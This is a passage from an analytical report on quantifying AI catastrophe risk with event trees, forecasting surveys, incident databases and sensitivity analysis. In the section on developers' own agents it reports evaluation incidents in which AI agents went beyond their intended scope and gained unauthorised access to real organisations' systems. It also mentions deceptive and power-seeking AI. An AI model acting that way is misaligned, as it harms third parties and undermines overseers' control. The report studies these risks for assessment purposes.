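| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 0.02 |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to lead to extinction than a nuclear catastrophe was. A plausible reason is that a nuclear war uses up its weapons and leaves some places out of range, while a hostile AI system might keep attacking the survivors. If so, an escalation probability estimated for one hazard shouldn't be used for another, even when the death tolls are the same.

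The main source of disagreement between the two groups also depended on the hazard. For AI, the experts' probability of catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters', but their ratios of extinction to catastrophe differed by a factor of only 1.4, so most of the disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would happen. For nuclear weapons, the catastrophe forecasts differed by a factor of two and the ratios by a factor of nearly four, so the groups disagreed more about escalation. The extinction forecasts alone don't reveal this contrast, because they differ by a factor of seven or eight for both hazards.

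These forecasts also cover a period, but the probabilities are low enough that the conversion matters little. It changes the AI experts' ratio from 0.25 to 0.24. A more serious problem is that dividing one median by another doesn't give the median of the individual ratios, because the middle forecaster on catastrophe may not be the middle forecaster on extinction. The calculation also assumes that nearly every extinction would first meet the definition of a catastrophe, which a slow decline in population might not.

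All of these numbers predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. More recent surveys don't replace them, because they don't pair the same two thresholds. The 2025 Delphi panel estimated the probability of catastrophe using a much lower threshold and had no separate level for extinction. Dividing the tournament's AI catastrophe forecasts for 2030, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35%, by the Delphi panel's 21.5% would be a mistake, because it would mix different experts and years, and the Delphi figure includes financial losses in which nobody dies. The Delphi experts were also specialists in AI risk without a tested forecasting record, and Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

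### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked directly how one event would change the probability of another. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about events that would make them more or less worried, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Panels of four to six experts and seven or eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of some of these events and, for each one, the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 if it happened. The superforecasters were all sceptical of the risk, which they put at 0.25% on average, while the experts were concerned about it and put it at 17%.

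In the table, the multiplier is the conditional probability of extinction divided by the forecaster's original estimate, averaged over the panel.

| Event | Superforecasters' probability | Multiplier | Experts' probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| Deceptive AI found after a costly incident, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
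| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6% | 23.2 | Not asked | Not asked |

"Administrative disempowerment" means that AI systems deprive many people of something basic. For example, they might freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or prevent at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election. Both groups rated this the most informative event for 2030. For the experts, a multiplier of 1.9 would raise the probability of extinction from 17% to about 32%.

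The superforecasters' 13-fold increase comes from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven had an average multiplier of about 1. Three of them wouldn't have changed their forecasts, and one would have lowered the probability. The figure for a million deaths also depends heavily on a single strong opinion. No question was statistically significantly more informative than another, so the table is better evidence of how individual forecasters reason than of how multipliers vary with severity.

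In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters also estimated the probability of extinction under combinations of events. Their average estimate without any conditions had by then risen to 0.94%, mostly because two of them had raised theirs about fourfold. The average rose to 6.2% on two conditions together: that AI had killed a million people and the response had been ineffectual, and that experts believed pathogens able to cause extinction would soon be cheap to make. If neither condition was met, the average was about half of the original 0.94%.

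The 6.2% can include extinction caused decades later by a different AI system from the one that killed the million. An event tree for the first incident would end long before then, and its branch probabilities shouldn't include the risk from other systems. Reading the 6.2% as an exceedance probability for that incident would therefore be a mistake. Going from a million deaths to eight billion takes almost four tenfold steps, so that reading would give a ratio of about 0.49 per step, compared with the 0.14 to 0.20 that Henderson and colleagues found in cyber insurance claims.

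### What a serious incident changes

An incident can raise the forecast probability of a later disaster without helping to cause it, for example by revealing that AI systems are harder to control than people had thought. McCaslin and colleagues allowed for this by not requiring the links in their trees to be causal. An incident may also prompt a response, such as stricter rules or better safeguards, that makes a later disaster less likely. The forecaster combines these effects in one conditional probability.

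An invented example shows how the response to a serious incident can offset the evidence of danger that the incident provides. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is easy to control and a 50% chance that it is hard. The probability of a later catastrophe is 2% if it is easy and 20% if it is hard, or 11% overall. A serious incident by 2030 has a 10% chance in the easy case and a 40% chance in the hard one. If the incident happens, the probability that AI is hard to control rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of a later catastrophe rises to 16.4%. If people respond with safeguards that halve the probability of catastrophe, it falls to 8.2%, below the original 11%. In this example, any response that reduces that probability by more than about a third leaves it lower than before the incident.

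The expected response also affects how multipliers vary with severity. A deceptive AI system that causes a costly incident might reveal a good deal without leading governments to act. An incident that kills a million people would be much stronger evidence of danger, but it would also put far more pressure on governments to act. The multiplier could rise or fall with severity, depending on which effect grows faster. The question about a million deaths can't settle this, because forecasters had to assume that the response was ineffectual, which excluded the effect that might have lowered their estimates.

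A simpler explanation for the experts' small multiplier for deceptive AI is that they already gave the event a 66% chance, so they would learn little from its occurrence. If a forecaster gives an event probability c, its occurrence can't multiply their probability of the final outcome by more than 1/c, which is about 1.5 for an event with a 66% chance. Rare events can have much larger multipliers, so multipliers could rise with severity simply because severe incidents are usually rarer than minor ones.

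An earlier adversarial collaboration by the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI risk to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Participants looked for possible events before 2030 that would most change their minds, and the events they considered included warning shots of rising severity. Neither group moved far toward the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

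That figure takes into account how unlikely the events are, so a severe warning shot can have a small expected effect even if it would transform someone's view. An event tree needs a forecast that assumes the incident has happened. The project also doesn't independently support the conditional trees, because the eight superforecasters who rated those questions had all taken part in it and the researchers drew the 11 experts from its list of candidates.

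In a tree that follows an incident over months or years, the response to the incident can have its own node. The analyst would ask experts for the probability of an effective response at each severity level, then for the probability of further harm with and without one. Two experts who both say that a large incident would leave the risk unchanged may have opposite reasons. One may expect people to learn nothing from the incident and not respond, while the other expects it to reveal more danger than people had thought and to prompt a response strong enough to offset that. Their answers at the response node would differ.

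## What incident records can say about branch probabilities

Incident records describe events that happened, so they are a natural check on the beliefs that experts report in surveys. To estimate a branch probability from them, an analyst needs to know how many incidents at each severity level tested a barrier, and in how many of those the barrier failed. Public databases contain some of the failures but very few of all the incidents in which a barrier was tested.

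### What the databases record and leave out

Giudici and colleagues analysed the 1,498 incidents that the MIT AI Incident Tracker held on 10 June 2026. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, because the tracker rates ten kinds of harm separately for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are rated 1 ("negligible") and 10 (0.7%) are rated 5.

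Even a count of ten incidents at level 5 looks high, because level 5 starts at $100 billion on the thresholds MIT FutureTech published, and ten direct losses of that size would be hard to overlook. When Mylius spot-checked an earlier version of the language model's ratings, about 20% of incidents seemed to have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Such errors matter most at the top level, where there are few true cases. As an invented example, suppose 100 incidents belong at level 4 and 10 at level 5, and the model rates 10% of the first group one level too high and 10% of the second group one level too low. Level 5 would then contain 19 incidents, almost twice the true number.

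Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database that happened between July 2014 and February 2025. Of these, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, so 96% were negligible or minor. These ratings are a poor measure of how badly people were hurt, because they come from a field about national-security impact. The three substantial incidents don't include the fatal crashes of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, although a single death would be enough for "substantial" on the MIT scale for physical harm. Two of the three weren't collisions; one involved a navigation app during a wildfire, and the other involved allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software. Abraham and colleagues caution that the field seems to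 capture regulatory or societal impact.

The databases also rarely record the number of opportunities for an incident, and accounting for it can reverse an apparent trend. US regulators recorded 537 incidents involving automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, because miles driven grew faster. Most AI systems have no equivalent of miles. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to substitute the number of GitHub stars on eight open-source tools. A branch probability needs an even narrower denominator, the number of times an incident reached the barrier at that branch.

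Incident records also rarely show whether each barrier worked. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, labelled 41 incidents with the system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. Outsiders seldom know the exact causes, and just over half of the labels were only "potential". None of the three categories covers safeguards that worked.

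Records of near misses would fill part of this gap. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied eight criteria for international escalation to ten incidents, including an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. It rated the harm the Moltbook incident did at 2–3 and the harm it could have done at 4–5. An event tree needs both ratings. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report them. They also describe a "detection asymmetry" in which developers can see an incident begin but often can't see the harm, while the people who can see the harm don't know how it began. As a result, neither group can follow a whole path through the event tree.

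### How reporting distorts the estimate

The AI Incident Database relies on media reports, which underrepresent minor events. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, Abraham and colleagues found at most 4 vehicle incidents a month in the database and up to 22 collisions a month in the state's records. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but incidents in the database rose because of the press coverage.

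The table below shows what happens when the chance of a report rises with severity. All its figures are invented.

| Final severity | Incidents | Chance of a report | Reports | Share of incidents | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 90% | 25% |
| Severe | 900 | 20% | 180 | 9% | 50% |
| Catastrophic | 100 | 90% | 90 | 1% | 25% |
| Total | 10,000 | | 360 | 100% | 100% |

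An analyst working from the reports would estimate a 75% probability that an incident is severe or worse, when the true probability is 10%. The analyst would estimate a 33% chance (90 out of 270) that a severe incident becomes catastrophic, when the true chance is also 10% (100 out of 1,000). The true exceedance ratio is the same at both steps, but the ratio in the records is more than twice as high at the lower step as at the upper one.

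An analyst who knows the reporting probabilities can undo the distortion by dividing each number of reports by its probability. For minor incidents, dividing 90 reports by 0.01 recovers the 9,000 incidents. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the smallest probability. If the analyst believed that 2% of minor incidents were reported instead of 1%, the estimate would fall to 4,500, and the estimated share of severe or worse incidents would rise from 10% to 18%.

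Reporting also interferes with the test of whether q, the probability that an incident escapes its barriers, is constant across levels of potential severity. If r(s) is the chance that an escaped incident of potential severity s gets into the records, then

P(s | escaped and recorded) = r(s) q(s) p(s) / Σₜ r(t) q(t) p(t).

The records depend only on the product of r and q, so a constant q with reporting that rises with severity produces the same records as a rising q with constant reporting. To distinguish the two cases, analysts need separate evidence about reporting, such as a comparison with a mandatory register.

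The stopped incidents can push the estimate the other way. In an invented example, a barrier fails in 10% of incidents at every severity level, and a database records half of the failures. The database also records 5% of the successes in minor incidents and 40% in potentially catastrophic ones, because narrowly averted disasters make news. With 1,000 incidents at each level, the apparent failure rate would be 53% for minor incidents (50 out of 95) and 12% for potentially catastrophic ones (50 out of 410). The barrier would wrongly appear to work much better in potentially catastrophic incidents.

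### When nothing has failed yet

At high severity levels, even perfect records would contain few cases. If a barrier fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

p = 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero severe ratings among 75 vehicle incidents would be compatible with a true share of up to 4%, even if the ratings were correct and the incidents were a random sample. For ten trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, and the exact bound is 26%. In the three-level loss example, ten years without an escape at the top level would not rule out the true value of 20%.

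Showing that a barrier fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure. A year without failures adds no trials if no incident reached the barrier. A busy company might collect 300 minor incidents in a year, but nobody will collect 300 potentially catastrophic ones. Drills can supply some of the missing trials. For instance, a company could practise restoring its backups 300 times, though a planned restoration may be easier than one in which an agent has also damaged the recovery tools.

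### Partial pooling

Suppose a company has good records of whether containment failed, but only for minor and severe incidents. It could estimate one probability from all the records and apply it at every severity level, including catastrophic. If it instead estimated each level separately, it would have no estimate for catastrophic incidents. Partial pooling is a compromise between these approaches, and the beta-binomial model is a simple way to do it.

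The model treats the failure probabilities at the different levels as draws from a single beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean, m, is the typical failure probability, and its strength, k, expresses how similar the levels are. If x of the n incidents at a level were failures, the estimate for that level is

(km + x) / (k + n).

This has the same effect as adding k imaginary incidents to the level, of which a share m were failures. In this invented example, k is 10 and m is 20%, the simple average of the two observed rates.

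| Potential severity | Failures / incidents | Constant | Separate | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 12 / 120 | 11.5% | 10% | 10.8% |
| Severe | 3 / 10 | 11.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Catastrophic | 0 / 0 | 11.5% | No estimate | 20% |

The estimate for minor incidents stays close to the observed 10% because 120 real incidents outweigh 10 imaginary ones. For severe incidents, the real and imaginary data count equally, so the estimate is 25%, halfway between 30% and 20%. The estimate for catastrophic incidents comes entirely from the beta distribution.

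At the catastrophic level, the two methods differ more in their uncertainty than in their estimates. The constant estimate has a 95% interval of about 7% to 18%, which is misleadingly narrow for catastrophic incidents because more than 90% of the data come from minor ones. Partial pooling gives an interval of about 3% to 48%, which is still too narrow because it treats m and k as known. Data from only two levels contain almost no information about how much levels vary, so the analyst should try several values of k or ask experts for it. The estimate for severe incidents falls to about 21% with k at 100 and rises to about 28% with k at 2.

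This version of the model also ignores the order of the levels. The observed rate rises from 10% to 30%, yet the estimate for the catastrophic level is 20%, because the model treats that level as no closer to severe than to minor. Extending a straight line in log-odds by another equal step would give 62%. The records can't show which is right. An analyst who thinks that larger incidents strain the barrier more could pool the levels around a sloping line instead of a single mean. Pooling also doesn't correct for reporting, so the analyst has to deal with that first.

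### Incidents involving developers' own agents

Tests of AI agents produce unusually complete records because the tester knows the total number of runs. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

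Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. The interval assumes that the runs were independent and had the same probability of an unsanctioned action, and neither seems to be true. Five of the seven models had no unsanctioned actions, so a single rate describes none of the models well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that some agents found and used material that another agent had left online. One run could therefore make an unsanctioned action in another more likely.

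The 8.2% is also probably higher than the rate per run in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, and the task was nearly impossible, which may have pushed them towards unusual methods. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI's acknowledgement that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. The rate in deployment is an average over all conditions of use, weighted by how common each one is, and this test covers one rare condition. Ordinary use involves vastly more runs, however, so the total number of such actions could still be large.

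In an event tree, an unsanctioned action would be the initiating event, and the 8.2% is how often it occurred under the test conditions. The branch probabilities concern what happened next. General monitoring detected the activity, though AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour. A human reviewer also rejected code that one agent had submitted, and AISI found no evidence of harm. A database of harms would omit these successes, but a single incident can't show how often such barriers work.

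Detection was much slower in a set of incidents at Anthropic. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

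A detection node needs a time limit. "Detected within an hour" and "detected within a year" have different probabilities, and only the first leaves much chance of limiting the damage. Without a time limit, the detection rate among known incidents is always 100%, because an incident has to be found before anyone can disclose it. Disclosure dates are also a poor guide to when incidents happen. Three incidents became public together because another company's announcement had prompted a search, so a count by publication date would show a sudden rise in July.

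The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. AISI's rate was roughly 1,900 times as high. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in tests and definitions. AISI counted any action beyond the intended scope in one demanding challenge, while Anthropic looked for unauthorised access across a large and varied collection of runs. Anthropic's count was also incomplete, as the fourth incident showed. Averaging the two rates would give a number with no clear meaning.

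All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. They count as four incidents for estimating how many organisations were affected, but as one failure with four results for estimating how often such partners' safeguards fail, because they provide evidence about only one partner.

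### Many minor harms from one cause

The rule for counting incidents can change how severe they appear as well as how many there are. In an invented example, a database contains 1,100 incidents, two of them severe. A single software fault caused 1,000 of the others, each costing a different shop $200,000. If these count as separate minor incidents, the probability that an incident is severe is 0.2% (2 out of 1,100). If they count as one severe incident with a loss of $200 million, the probability rises to 3% (3 out of 101), about 16 times as high, although the total loss is the same.

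The same choice affects the evidence about barriers. Suppose a payment check stops all 1,000 attempts that result from one fault. If the attempts are treated as independent trials, the upper bound on the check's failure rate is 0.3%. But the check may have worked every time for the same reason, and a different fault might get past it every time. If the attempts count as one trial, the upper bound is 95%.

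Laws also differ on whether related incidents should be combined. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining related ones. DORA, the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause. Insurers have a similar concern about what they call accumulation, and RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause it.

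Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a technical, capability or contextual cause within a set period. They apply this to the sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. They argue that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but that the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5. However, they also report that the case scored 3 in several categories of harm on their quantified scale, and no higher in any. The scale has no rule for combining categories, so the higher rating rests on judgement. An analyst who wanted to use that rating would have to state such a rule before comparing severity levels.

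Some harms have no separate incidents to combine. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their problems, but any harm it does to them is continuous and has no initiating event. For such "standing conditions", Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of harm and escalating when it rises abnormally above a baseline. An event tree could then start from that rise, with branch probabilities for whether the developer notices it and whether a change to the model brings the rate back down.

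## Testing how much the result depends on each probability

Incident records contain little evidence about how often barriers fail in the largest incidents, so analysts need to know how much their results depend on those probabilities. They can find out with *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing a model's inputs to see how much its result changes.

In the three-level example, 90 incidents a year threatened $1 million each, nine threatened $100 million each and one threatened $10,000 million. With escape probabilities of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.20, the expected loss was about $2,056 million a year. Suppose the companies that bear these losses could prevent all of them with a safeguard costing $1,000 million a year. If they care only about expected cost, they should buy the safeguard whenever the expected loss exceeds $1,000 million a year. All the figures in this example and its variations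 below are invented.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input and keep the others fixed. The table shows the expected loss when the escape probability at one level is set to 0.02 or 0.50 and the probabilities at the other two levels keep their original values.

| Level changed | Expected loss at 0.02 | Expected loss at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2,056 million | $2,099 million |
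| $100 million | $2,020 million | $2,452 million |
| $10,000 million | $256 million | $5,056 million |

A *switching value* is the value of an input at which the decision changes. The two lower levels contribute $55.8 million, so the expected loss in millions of dollars is 55.8 + 10,000q, where q is the escape probability at the top level. The switching value of q is about 0.094, where the expected loss reaches $1,000 million. Two experts who put q at 0.15 and 0.40 would both favour buying the safeguard, but two who put it at 0.05 and 0.15 would reach different decisions, even though their estimates are closer. The escape probabilities at the lower levels have no switching value here, because the top level alone contributes $2,000 million.

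This method can miss the effect of errors in two inputs at once. If the top level had one incident every two years instead of one a year, the expected loss would be $1,056 million, and the companies should still buy the safeguard. Halving q from 0.20 to 0.10 would give the same result. But if both were halved, the expected loss would be $556 million and the safeguard would cost too much.

### Monte Carlo simulation

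A Monte Carlo simulation, like SaferAI's, varies all the inputs at once by drawing each one from a probability distribution. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (De Persis, Bosque and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to estimate the risk of a spacecraft exploding during a controlled re-entry. An expert gives a range, and the paper fits a beta distribution with 95% of its probability inside that range.

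Analysts should check that the fitted distribution matches what the expert said. In one example, De Persis and colleagues report a beta distribution with parameters 2.5 and 120 for an expert's range of 1% to 5%. The central 95% of that distribution runs from about 0.3% to 5%, so it includes much lower probabilities than the expert intended.

The shape of the distribution can matter as much as its range. If the top-level q lies between 0.02 and 0.50 and every value is equally likely, there is an 84% chance that q exceeds the switching value. If the analyst instead spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of q, so that q is as likely to be between 0.02 and 0.04 as between 0.20 and 0.40, the chance is only 52%. An expert who gives only a lowest and a highest value hasn't chosen between these distributions.

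### When the inputs are wrong in the same direction

Many simulations draw each input independently. Jackson and colleagues note that some models in the style of FAIR, a framework for estimating the cost of cyber risks, treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. These assumptions can make the result look too certain.

Suppose a top-level incident happens only if two barriers fail. Experts think the first fails with probability 0.1 or 0.5, each equally likely. They think the same about the second barrier, given that the first has failed. The table compares independent draws of the two probabilities with draws in which the experts are either too optimistic about both barriers or too pessimistic about both.

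| | Independent draws | Errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that q is 0.01 | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that q is 0.05 | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that q is 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| Average q | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Expected loss | $956 million | $1,356 million |

With independent draws, a high value for one barrier often comes with a low value for the other, so the extremes are less common. Correlation also raises the average q, here by enough to change the decision. The effect grows with the number of barriers. With five barriers like these, all five would have the higher failure probability in about 3% of draws if the errors are independent, and in 50% if they match.

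This correlation between the experts' errors can exist even if the analyst has correctly allowed for one barrier's failure making another's more likely. Touzet and colleagues mention one possible cause: experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. That could push their estimates for several barriers up together. Underestimating the next AI model could push them all down.

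The elicitation method can itself correlate the errors in the events' probabilities. To save the experts' time, De Persis and colleagues ask each expert for a probability range for only one event, the "cornerstone", which is the one the expert is most confident about. The expert then rates the other events as more or less likely than the cornerstone or one another, on a scale from "equally" to "absolutely", and the researchers use these ratings to scale the cornerstone's range up or down for each event. If the cornerstone's range is too low, the other ranges will tend to be too low as well. Yet the simulation draws the events' probabilities independently.

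SaferAI uses one expert's answers throughout each simulation run, which keeps an optimist's low estimates together but can't represent an error that the whole panel shares. The loss-of-control bowtie draws its threat probabilities independently, which is one reason its interval is so narrow. Analysts rarely have data on how strongly errors are correlated, so they can run the simulation first with no correlation and then with the strongest plausible correlation. If both results lead to the same decision, they don't need a better estimate of the correlation.

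### Variance-based indices

After a simulation, an analyst may want to know which inputs cause most of the uncertainty. *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the result. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance, as Xᵢ changes, of the result averaged over the other inputs. In the two-barrier example with independent draws, each barrier has an index of 41%. The remaining 18% comes from their interaction, because increasing one barrier's failure probability raises the result more when the other's is high. The *total-effect index* includes the interaction and is 59% for each barrier. In the three-level example, if every escape probability is drawn independently and uniformly between 0.02 and 0.50, the top level accounts for 99% of the variance.

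These indices can help a team decide which probability to study first, but they are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. If the errors for the two barriers always match, learning either probability reveals the other, so both have a first-order index of 100%. An index can also be large when the decision isn't in doubt, for example when the whole range of results lies above $1,000 million.

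Here, *Shapley values* instead explain the change from one estimate to another. Murray and colleagues use them to divide the effect of AI on cyber risk among the factors in their models. Because the factors are multiplied together, the calculation uses logarithms. If AI doubled the number of attacks and quadrupled their chance of success, harm would rise eightfold, and the method would attribute one third of the change to the number of attacks and two thirds to the chance of success.

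### Testing the constant-probability assumption

These methods test only the inputs that the analyst varies. If a tree uses the same escape probability for every severity level, changing that probability doesn't test whether it should differ between levels.

In the three-level example, a constant q of 0.0254 gives 2.54 escapes a year and an expected loss of $279 million. Doubling q raises the loss to $558 million. For the loss to reach $1,000 million, q would have to be 0.091, which implies about nine escapes a year. Companies with good records showing only two or three a year could reasonably rule that out and decide against the safeguard, and their decision would appear to pass the sensitivity test.

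A direct test is to let q rise or fall with severity while keeping the total at 2.54 escapes a year. The table below uses the log-odds curve from the earlier discussion of alternatives to a constant q, with the intercept set to hold that total.

| Slope | q at $1 million | q at $100 million | q at $10,000 million | Expected loss | Buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.63 | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.198 | $2,041 million | Yes |
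| 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | $279 million | No |
| −0.63 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.002 | $32 million | No |

The decision depends on the slope, even though all three versions fit the same yearly count. The slope also has a switching value of about 0.38, at which each tenfold rise in potential loss multiplies the odds of escape by about 1.46. The analyst can ask experts whether the odds rise faster or slower than that, which may be easier to judge than the exact q for a $10,000 million incident.

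An analyst should report changes to the constant separately from changes to the slope, because the first test a parameter and the second test the model's structure. The report should also state what stayed fixed. Keeping the number of escapes fixed makes sense if the records are complete. If many small escapes go unreported, it may be better to fix q at the level with the best evidence.

The slopes should also reflect what experts know about the barriers. Slopes of −0.63 and +0.63 are the same size but may not be equally plausible. In a tree with several nodes, the analyst can change the slope at one node at a time, for example by letting containment get worse with severity while a confirmation prompt works equally well at every level. A sudden rise in q at the top level is also worth testing, in case a barrier works normally until an incident overwhelms it.

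### The dispute over averages

When an analyst has to report an uncertain probability as a single number, the choice of average can matter a great deal. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, argues that "means are misleading" when a model multiplies conditional probabilities that are uncertain over orders of magnitude. It uses Joe Carlsmith's 2021 six-step model of AI catastrophe, which includes whether safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI and whether a misbehaving system could gain enough power to disempower humanity.

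The essay uses a survey of 42 people about the six steps. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. The essay also reports 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. About half the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's main estimate, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the results, calculated from their odds.

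So many results are low because a single low answer can make the product low, and no high answer can offset it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves it unchanged. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations. If there is a 50% chance of ten billion civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the mean is five billion, but finding none would hardly be surprising.

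That analogy works less well for a decision about risk. If q is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.25, the probability that the next incident escapes is their ordinary average, 0.13. The companies' expected loss would then be $1,356 million, so they should buy the safeguard. The geometric mean of the odds gives a q of 0.055 and an expected loss of $604 million, so using it would wrongly lead them not to buy the safeguard.

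When the inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so uncertainty alone doesn't lower it. The ordinary mean of the essay's simulations is about 9.7%, roughly six times its main estimate of 1.6%. The starting figure of 18.7% was higher mainly because the essay had also averaged the answers to each step using odds. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from changing how the results were averaged, and doesn't show that allowing for uncertainty lowers the expected risk.

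The essay argues more persuasively for looking at the whole distribution. Suppose the companies could find out whether q is 0.01 or 0.25 before deciding. At 0.01, they would skip the safeguard and expect to lose $156 million a year. At 0.25, they would buy it for $1,000 million. Their average cost would be $578 million, so the information would save them $422 million a year compared with always buying. The mean alone doesn't show this, because a q known to be exactly 0.13 would give the same expected loss and leave nothing to learn. The essay similarly recommends more research into whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

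The median shows whether the risk is more likely than not to be below a given level, but it can be far from the mean. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, the human panel's distribution of total risk was so skewed that the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the results. Setting a budget based on expected harm requires the mean, while a company deciding how much money to hold in reserve may need a high percentile of its yearly losses.

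The essay's distribution also depends on drawing each step's probability independently. Its author admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If the same few people gave low probabilities for several steps, mixing their answers with everyone else's would spread the low values over more simulations and produce too many low-risk results. When the author later removed the most extreme answers as a check, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

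### Intervals and degrees of belief

An analyst who doesn't trust any distribution can put lower and upper bounds on a branch probability. If the top-level q is between 0.10 and 0.40, the expected loss is between $1,056 million and $4,056 million, and the companies should buy the safeguard wherever q lies in that range. An interval of 0.05 to 0.40 includes the switching value, so it doesn't settle the decision. Bounds need no assumption about how experts' errors are correlated, but they widen quickly when multiplied along a path. Five barriers that each fail with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 give a q anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.031.

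*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a May brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes another way to describe ignorance. If someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence supports a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls the *Belief* in a star. Up to four sides could have a star, so the *Plausibility* is four in six. The gap between them represents ignorance. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resembled the visible ones would give a probability of one in three.

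Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A stated probability of 25% could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In the second case, the person knows almost nothing, and the 25% comes from dividing 0.001 by the sum of 0.001 and 0.003. That calculation relies on a strong assumption. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead would give almost 50%.

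This could clarify some disagreements. Lohn shows that one group could put the risk of extinction at 25% and another at 0.1% even though both had a Belief of 0.0005. The groups would differ only in how much evidence they saw against extinction and how much they thought they didn't know.

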